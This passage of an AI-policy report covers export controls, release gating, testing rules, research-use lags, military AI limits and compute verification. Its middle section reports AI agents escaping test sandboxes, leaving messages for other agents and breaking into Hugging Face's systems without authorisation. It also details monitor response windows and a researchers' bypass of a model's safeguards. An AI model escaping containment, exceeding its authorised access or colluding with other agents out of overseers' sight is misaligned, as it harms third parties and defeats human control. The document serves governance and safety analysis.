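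Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The letter did not describe the concern in detail or name any test that the models had failed. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

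Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the suspension did little to reduce access to hacking ability. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong, but that doesn't establish whether other models could do the same thing.

On 26 June the department let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

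The legal authority for the restriction was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first lets officials set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets them require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a worldwide restriction on every foreign person.

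It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since a customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights. The government would likely reply that foreign users could distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the same regulations do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the source code. Mayer Brown adds that the department had said in three published opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

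The department acted quickly, which matters if a dangerous model is already in use, but it did so without a review by other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress such a review was unnecessary. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants a law that sets a transparent process based on technical facts.

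### OpenAI's three decisions

The government also put milder pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports. According to Mayer Brown's account of a 26 June launch, which does not name the developer, the company agreed, shared the partners' names with officials and called the arrangement a short-term step.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous they could be. On 1 September, the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT users within days. The rating did not prevent a public version, but that version refuses advanced cyber requests as a result. Only a small group of testers could use the full cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access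 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), though OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Holding back the launch suited this problem better than vetting customers, which would have done little because a careful hospital or bank could have given the model an innocent task and still suffered damage. Again, the company made the decision under its own rules and did not need a regulator's approval.

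### Who can stop a launch

The US government had considered a compulsory check in the spring. An early draft of an executive order would have made review before release mandatory, and officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft, ready in May, made review voluntary. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House postponed the order in late May, after inviting AI executives to a signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

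President Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access and work with it to choose the first outside users. The order states that nothing in its section on releases authorises compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department could still use other laws, and did so ten days after the signing.

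| Rule | Before launch | After launch | What officials examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No approval needed, but the developer must notify the Commission and test the model | The Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Systemic risk and breaches of the Act |
| China's rules on generative AI | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Regulators can suspend the service | Mostly what the model says |
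| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No new power to withdraw a model | A classified test of cyber ability |
| US export-control letter | Licence required for foreign users | The same, for a model already in use | No published test |

The European Commission gained the power to restrict models in August 2026. If a developer ignores an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the clearest legal power in the table, but it mostly takes effect after a model has gone on sale.

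China comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should put at least 1,000 sample questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. Much of this testing concerns political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules also exempt models not offered to the public in mainland China.

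The American order leaves much to officials' discretion. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that it contains no criteria for choosing the first outside users. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears that the government could use this discretion against companies it has quarrelled with. Anthropic was already in court over a Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The government finished the details of the voluntary framework in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

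CAISI already had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. OpenAI wants Congress to require such tests for the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that this would also help OpenAI commercially, since large companies can afford the tests and cheap Chinese models with published weights might lose the American market.

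### Use inside the company, theft and published weights

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. A rule on release would not have required that review. The 30 days in the American order are counted back from when outside partners get a model, not from first use by the developer's staff. The lack of rules on internal use matters most for a model that can speed up research on its successor. The June letter did restrict use inside the company, but only by barring foreign employees.

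A gate also fails if someone steals the weights. The Rand Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to do it, including bribery and physical break-ins, and concludes that a defence against the strongest states' best efforts would take years to build. Limiting how much data can leave the servers is a useful precaution. The 100-billion-weight model described earlier, running on 1,000 H100s, sends out about 2,000 answers a second, or 8 megabytes at 4 kilobytes each. If the connection allowed no more than that, copying the 200-gigabyte file would take seven hours and use all the outgoing capacity, compared with three minutes on a fast connection. A thief who hid the file in one per cent of the traffic would need about a month. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building.

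Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model. The European Commission could order a European developer to withdraw such an open-weight model, but people who had already downloaded it would keep working copies. Any check therefore has to come before publication and cover what the model could do after others remove its refusals and train it further.

### What a delay of four months is worth

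Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. With that average lag, anyone could have downloaded a model like Mythos Preview by early August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced it. Vetting and refusals would then not have stopped anyone with the hardware to run such a model from having the same ability.

The estimate is only a rough guide to how long a gate will work, because it describes general capability, and open models may take more or less time to catch up in hacking. A gate may also lengthen the lag, because rivals cannot distil a model without access to it. In April a White House memo accused Chinese groups of copying American models in this way on an industrial scale, according to the Los Angeles Times. Fable 5's public release gave rivals some access again, though its refusals made the cyber abilities harder to copy.

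Defenders may need only a short delay. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an attacker cannot use it, even with an equally good model. Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. The browser maker Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version.

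Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and they had repaired 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. If the maintainers made all 75 repairs in the 45 days since the announcement, repairing the other 1,282 flaws at that pace would take more than two years. Of 1,596 flaws of every severity, 97 had known repairs, according to Anthropic figures relayed by Openwall's security mailing list (2026).

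Anthropic expected repairs to speed up, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But 90 days is most of a four-month lead, and a flaw reported on 22 May could have stayed open until 20 August. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of repairs suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had already said that details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Both points are fair, but without the details outsiders cannot judge for themselves how much the delay achieved.

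The delay helped organisations that could repair their own code quickly much more than it helped people who rely on code maintained by overworked volunteers. Paying for more maintainers during those four months might have protected more people than extending the delay. Companies fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks without the gated model, using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

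Delaying a model's release may help less against other dangers. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen that quickly.

### Checking that a gate is closed

An inspector can check a public release fairly easily by opening a customer account, sending the model forbidden requests and seeing whether it answers. If 300 varied attempts all fail, she can be about 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 5 per cent. That figure assumes attackers make the same kinds of attempt. Real attackers look for the weakest point and share what works, so inspectors also need skilled testers who spend weeks looking for weaknesses.

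A regulator must also ensure that the public gets the model it approved. The developer could deposit a copy of the approved version, and the inspector could put the same questions to that copy and to the public service, then compare the probabilities they give for each token. Large differences would suggest that the developer had changed the model. The inspector would need to test the classifiers separately, because the developer can loosen them without changing the model's weights.

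Vetted access is harder to check from outside. Inspectors would need the list of approved users, evidence of how the company vetted them, and records of what those users did with the model. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default, which an auditor could examine. But some approved security customers can keep an arrangement under which Anthropic stores none of their data. Approved users can also pass answers on to someone else.

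The rule must also define release. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents evidence that some partners had Mythos Preview well before 7 April, and disputes whether that early access was a "public deployment" under Anthropic's policy. A law could avoid this dispute by defining release as the first use by anyone outside the company. The developer would then have to report that date, and inspectors could compare it with contracts, payments and server logs.

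It is much harder to verify that a developer has not released a model to anyone. A company could let an intelligence service use one over a private connection, leaving inspectors no public product to test. Evaluators embedded in a private company at its invitation might notice this. In a state laboratory, inspectors would need access to the data centre that runs the model.

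## Restrictions on testing and use

A nuclear test ban is useful because it limits what weapon designers can learn. Under a ban on testing AI models, developers could still run a model but would not know whether it was dangerous. Governments therefore have good reason to regulate how developers test models, but little reason to forbid testing.

Tests of how well a model can hack can themselves do damage. Evaluators switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, give it a hard target and run it thousands of times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles.

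### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI's models got out of isolated environments during a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Without human direction, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning signs to two months before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an AI agent left a message for other agents. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked the alert to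 the attack the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July. It calls the episode a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by an outside organisation. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests.

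OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

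The companies imposed these limits on themselves and decided when their own repairs were good enough to start again. Unlike a nuclear moratorium, the pauses also interrupted safety work. Outside evaluators could learn nothing new about how well Anthropic's unreleased models hacked while the company denied them access. OpenAI reduced the disruption by moving safety research to its more secure systems first.

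### Isolation, monitoring and notice

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, evaluators must keep the model in a sealed environment with no internet access and check the seal before each evaluation. These precautions would probably have prevented the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, because an outside organisation had left an internet connection open by mistake. They would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the models exploited flaws in the barriers. OpenAI now wants several barriers, so that one failure does not let a model reach the internet.

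Other rules cover how evaluators write prompts and choose tasks. In the July incidents, evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to treat real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic now wants prompts to give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured. Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and 93 per cent of the tasks that its agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

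Monitoring can detect unsafe activity that isolation fails to prevent. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had not fully applied them to its internal tests. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of test records after the event.

Under OpenAI's new system, software is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) describes an automatic pause if they cannot, but in OpenAI's August account staff stop the run themselves. A law should specify whether the pause must be automatic, since researchers may be slow to stop their own experiment. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in the hour before the run stopped. Anthropic's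 new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, but a false alarm will then ruin a legitimate test.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company that ran them on 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2,000 more. A careless competitor could save that computing power by not monitoring, which is a good argument for making monitoring compulsory.

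A duty to notify the authorities could have brought in outsiders sooner. If OpenAI had been required to report the first unauthorised internet connection its staff noticed, it would have done so about six weeks before the intrusion. The effect of such a duty depends heavily on how the law defines a reportable event. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" in a proposed American framework with the wording of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against infrastructure. Four years later, what counts as reportable under that law is still unsettled. A company could reasonably decide that a brief connection that harmed nobody was not critical. A duty to report any connection outside a test's declared scope would be clearer, although officials would receive many trivial reports.

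| Incident | Sealed environment, checked beforehand | Live monitoring with power to stop | Duty to report unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Not enough without further barriers | Would probably have caught it | Could have alerted officials in late May |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Would probably have prevented them | Could have caught them if the monitor knew the test's limits | Little help until Anthropic found them in July |
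| UK AISI's test | No help, because AISI gave the model internet access on purpose | Could have caught it if the monitor knew the test's limits | Only after the event |

Someone must also find out why a model misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests starting with a narrower one to give the public the basic facts.

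Rules should cover any run in which a frontier model can use tools. Rules confined to tests would have missed the message of 12 May, which an agent left during training. An experiment by Anthropic supports the broader scope. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on, then put it in simulated hacking tests, where it was willing to break out of its simulated environment and attack other companies' simulated systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree there. The company had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, but some flawed tasks still got through.

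Isolation is still necessary even with better training. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test with a deliberate fault in the environment and no permitted way to complete the task.

### Using a model to build its successor

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) considers automated AI research one of the most consequential uses of a model inside the company that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) discusses California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that bear on internal use. Neither law limits which models a company may use for research.

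Models already do much of this work. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. After studying Anthropic from the inside for several months, METR estimated that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how long the acceleration might last.

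Lifland and colleagues propose a time lag as an alternative to fixed shares of computing power. A company could use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, had passed since the model finished training. If training ended in January, customers could use the model at once, but the company's researchers would have to wait until October.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of the effect. With a seven-month lag, its researchers would have been using March's agents in October. Those agents succeeded half as often as October's at two-to-four-hour tasks. At four-to-eight-hour tasks, they succeeded 13 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for October's. The proposal does not restrict harnesses, so researchers could recover some of the loss by running the older models in a better one.

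A lag slows progress most when AI research is feeding on itself fastest. Suppose progress depends entirely on the ability, A, of the AI that does the research. If a company always uses its newest model, ability grows like this, with t in months:

dA/dt = k × A(t)

A nine-month lag changes the equation to:

dA/dt = k × A(t − 9)

Growth then settles at a rate s, where s = k × e^(−9s). With the lag, ability that would have doubled every six months doubles about every 11 months, and ability that would have doubled every two months doubles about every six. The real effect would be smaller, because human researchers and additional chips also contribute.

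Lifland and colleagues also support the lag because a sufficiently capable model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the model's own aims. The lag delays when such a model can work on its successor, and evaluators could use those months to study the model.

Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. Lifland and colleagues mention this requirement when discussing their risk ceiling, but the lag also depends on it. Launching a training run clearly counts, but other work is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents write some of the software that serves models to users, and that software can also speed up the company's own experiments. A security engineer might use the newest model to repair a training cluster, which protects the weights but also keeps research going. Safety tests need an exemption, since evaluators cannot test a new model without running it, but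 a company could then describe ordinary experiments as safety tests.

Auditors could not settle many of these cases by reading individual conversations. Classifying accounts and machines would be simpler. Research staff and research clusters would get only older models, a separate team would test the new one, and access logs would record who had used which weights. Researchers would lose the new model even for harmless chores, but auditors could check compliance. The rule would also need to cover suppliers and rival companies' models. Otherwise a laboratory could buy research from a start-up that used the newest model, or its staff could use a competitor's model through an ordinary customer account.

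One reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. If the nine months begin after pre-training, a company can improve an old model through post-training and use it immediately. If they begin after the last change to the weights, even a small safety fix means waiting another nine months. The same reader feared that capabilities would build up without feedback from real use to show whether the models were safe. Another reader objected that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it once an audit threatened to slow its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry.

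Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would wait for evidence of danger. Governments would define thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that made further automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing progress would do more good than harm. Their approach interferes less with harmless research than a lag does, but someone has to recognise in time that a company has reached a threshold. A lag doesn't require measuring capability, so it is easier to enforce if auditors can agree on what counts as AI research.

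### Human control of military decisions

Governments can also limit how their armed forces use AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting.

The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 may go further. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but its report did not mention military decisions.

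Bessent's two phrases set different limits. If humans must take part in any military decision, a computer could not even reroute a supply lorry by itself, whereas a drone might be free to attack a single vehicle if the limit covers only major actions. It is also unclear what human involvement would require. An officer who receives 30 recommended targets in ten minutes has 20 seconds for each and could approve them all without checking any. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to humans. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their opponents. Careful human review would slow them somewhat.

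The 2024 pledge is clearer because it covers a single decision, but Lamberth and Scharre think a rival probably could not observe a limit on AI's role in nuclear command. Each government therefore has to rely on the other's interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war. Because that interest is strong, the promise is easy to keep, but it may not change what either government does.

Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states comply. Fear that a rival will respond in kind matters more. Still, the lack of a written text from Shenzhen is a weakness, because a text would help each side know what the other expects.

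### A drone before and after a software update

Lamberth and Scharre argue that a weapons ban is likely to work if states want it and it is practicable. Whether states want it depends on whether they find the weapon horrible enough to outweigh its military value. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, or threatens political stability. To be practicable, a ban needs a clear rule that states can obey, a way to verify compliance, and as few parties as possible whose participation is necessary.

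A treaty might ban firing without human approval of each target. A small armed drone might find vehicles by itself but wait for an operator's approval before it fires. A software update could remove that wait.

The update has obvious military value because the original drone cannot fire if an enemy jams its radio link, while the updated one continues to attack. Early rules on submarines had a similar flaw. They required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which left the submarine vulnerable to even lightly armed ships. Germany initially tried to comply in the First World War. Many governments would find an unsupervised drone horrible because it might kill civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. But Lamberth and Scharre warn that belief in AI's superhuman precision could weaken such concerns, whether or not the belief is justified.

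The rule is fairly clear because it requires one human approval for each target. Exceptions, such as letting drones fire freely in self-defence, would make it less clear. The rule may be harder to obey than it looks, because an army may install the same update on thousands of drones, and one programming error could put them all in violation. In 1940, a few off-course bombers were enough to end restraint in bombing London and Berlin.

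Verification is the worst problem. The drone looks the same before and after the update, and an inspector who examined its software one day would not know what it ran the next. Observing it in battle would reveal little more, because an attack looks the same whether or not an operator approved it. An agreement between the United States and China would also not be enough, because many countries can build small drones.

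Governments could ban all small armed drones regardless of their software. Inspectors could see whether a drone carried a weapon, but armed forces that already depend on such drones would be reluctant to give them up. Lamberth and Scharre note that states may find it easier to ban weapons they have not yet integrated into their forces.

Engineers could also store the approved code in read-only memory or build it into a special-purpose chip, so an ordinary update could not change it. Inspectors could then open a few drones chosen at random, much as New START inspectors chose missiles. This would show that the drones needed an approval signal before they could fire, but not that a person had sent the signal, since a computer at the operator's desk could do that.

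Rules on behaviour are easier to check when rivals meet regularly in peacetime. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could agree on how autonomous naval vessels should behave near other ships and how armed ones should signal that they are about to escalate. A ship could run any software as long as it kept to the agreed behaviour. An update could change that behaviour overnight, but the other navy could notice the change at the next encounter.

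## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Many limits on AI, especially a training cap, depend on knowing what the chips in a data centre have been used for. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP and a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Every quarter, the company reports that it carried out no training run above the cap there because it was using the chips to serve customers and run small experiments. Inspectors from a rival country want to check this, and the company wants them to be able to do so without seeing its models, data or code.

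*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that it accounts for the time of all known chips, and that nobody is hiding another data centre. The last part calls for different methods, such as tracking chips from the factory.

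Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that record network traffic, power sensors combined with re-running some of the work, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. They limit this to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

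### Counting chips and accounting for their time

Inspectors would start by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the company's list. Security cameras could then show whether any chips left the building. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections immediately if they granted inspectors physical access (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Chips could also help verify their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. A fast enough reply would show that the chip was near the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could send its replies from a place where the chip wasn't.

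Inspectors can use the chip count to work out how much computing the facility could have done. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days. At 40 per cent of top speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 293,000 chip-days, or about a third of the quarter's total. Under an approach known as compute accounting, the company only has to explain enough chip-days that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

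If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips' time, 45,000 chip-days remain unexplained each quarter. A company that secretly used all of them would need about 20 months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across quarters. The MIRI draft treaty sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would take only 29,300 chip-days, less than the unexplained time in a single quarter, so a cap that low requires much more precise accounting.

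To account for its computing time, the company keeps a record of each job, including the chips, program and data it used and the result. At first it gives inspectors only a hash of each record, so that it cannot change the record later without their noticing. The inspectors then choose some records at random and check them under conditions that protect the contents. The company must hand over the hashes before it learns which records the inspectors will choose, or it could prepare accurate records for those jobs alone.

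### Power and network measurements

A company could still falsify its records, so inspectors need measurements to check them against. Baker and colleagues suggest sensors for power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors might detect hidden work if declared jobs take suspiciously long, if the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or if the pattern of power use does not fit them.

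The first sign can be hard to interpret. Suppose the company says its customers' work ran at 30 per cent of the chips' top speed, when it ran at 40 per cent. The work would then have taken three-quarters of the declared time, freeing 225,000 chip-days a quarter, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how efficiently each job should run, and Baker and colleagues list producing such estimates as an unsolved research problem.

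Network taps copy some of the data travelling between chips or servers. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, while chips that answer customers mostly exchange data within small groups and send out text. If the company declares that its chips are answering customers but the taps record a training pattern, the declaration is probably false.

Taps between racks of servers miss what happens inside each rack. To see all the communication between chips, engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware that carries it, which is often proprietary or packaged with the chips. Taps also reveal little if the traffic is encrypted and the company keeps the key. Keeping margins of error small might require a tap or sensor on every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less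 precise.

### Telling training from inference

Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell training from inference by power use alone if a state was trying to mislead them. It could add pointless calculations to make the two look alike. Temporary access to the company's code would help, because inspectors could record what known jobs look like on the same machines and compare later readings with those records.

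They find it more promising to make large training runs impractical than to recognise them. Engineers would divide the data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data at full speed, but the group's connection to the outside would carry little more than text.

By the earlier estimate for a model with 100 billion weights, a group of 128 H100s produces about 256 answers, or roughly 1 megabyte of text, a second. In ordinary training, each group would have to share its adjustments to the weights with the others. One full set of adjustments is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at 1 megabyte a second, whereas large training runs normally exchange adjustments every few seconds or minutes. Distributed training methods that combine results only occasionally would be slowed less, so the limit on connection speed would need a wide safety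 margin.

The same limit would hinder reinforcement learning spread over many groups. Such a run looks like inference while it generates answers, which takes much of its time, but the groups must also receive updated weights. Inspectors could set up the limit with small changes to existing equipment and without reading any code, but they would need physical access to check that nobody had added a cable.

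A bandwidth limit does not stop a company from using a model's answers as training data elsewhere. It also does not suit a facility that is allowed to train models up to the cap, because permitted training needs fast connections too. At such a facility, inspectors would need evidence about the training runs themselves.

### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes collecting this evidence from the chips' memory. His scheme works in several steps:

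1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly stops the work and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The timing must be random, because otherwise the company could swap in false weights just before the copy.
2. The chip calculates a hash of this snapshot and stores it where the company cannot alter it. The company keeps the snapshot itself.
3. For every training run, the company keeps a transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved along the way. It gives inspectors hashes of the transcript.
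4. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, or have the company send the chips to a neutral site. They read the stored hashes and check for physical tampering.
5. The company must produce a transcript that explains each snapshot. If the transcript is genuine, it shows how much computation went into the model.

Inspectors do not need to visit every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in that year comes down to:

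n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − u × g)

Here p is the desired chance of detecting the run, u is the share of the company's chips that took part, and g is the chance that a participating chip has logged a snapshot in the period under inspection. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, so g is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. In one of his examples, the run takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost equal to the cap used here. That is a year's work for 314 H100s at full speed. If the company has 100,000 H100s, u is 0.314 per cent, and inspectors need to examine about 771 chips during the year for a 90 per cent chance of finding one that took part. For the facility with 10,000 chips, they need to examine about 76.

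The guarantee does not cover runs that end just above the cap. A snapshot from before the run crossed the cap doesn't prove a violation, since the company could have stopped there. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs that continue to about twice the cap. Inspectors can compensate by halving the threshold at which they start to look, but they would then have to inspect about twice as many chips.

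Shavit estimated that inspectors covering 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would need to examine 232,000 of them a year to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would double the number of inspectors needed if the chips had the same average speed. Lowering the cap to 10^24 FLOP would raise the number another tenfold, to more than 4,000.

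The scheme depends on several things that do not yet exist. Inspectors must trust the built-in software, and therefore the chipmaker that wrote it. Many chips already in use lack the security features the scheme requires. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the logging software to tell a training run from these. Until someone finds one, governments would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would not cover those chips.

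The hardest problem is that a company could submit a false transcript. It could, for instance, falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random weights a model has before training. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a known program generates from a short code. This would also stop a company from passing off one long run as several short ones, because each short run would have to start from fresh random weights. Companies could also commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces some of its own training data during training.

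### Re-running a sample of the work

To test whether a transcript is genuine, inspectors could repeat the training, but repeating all of it would cost as much as the original. Shavit adapts a method called proof of learning, which an earlier group of researchers devised to help developers show that they had trained a model. The inspectors take a saved copy of the weights, W₁, and the next one, W₂, from some steps later. They repeat only the steps between them and compare their own result, W₂′, with the company's:

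distance between W₂′ and W₂ < ε

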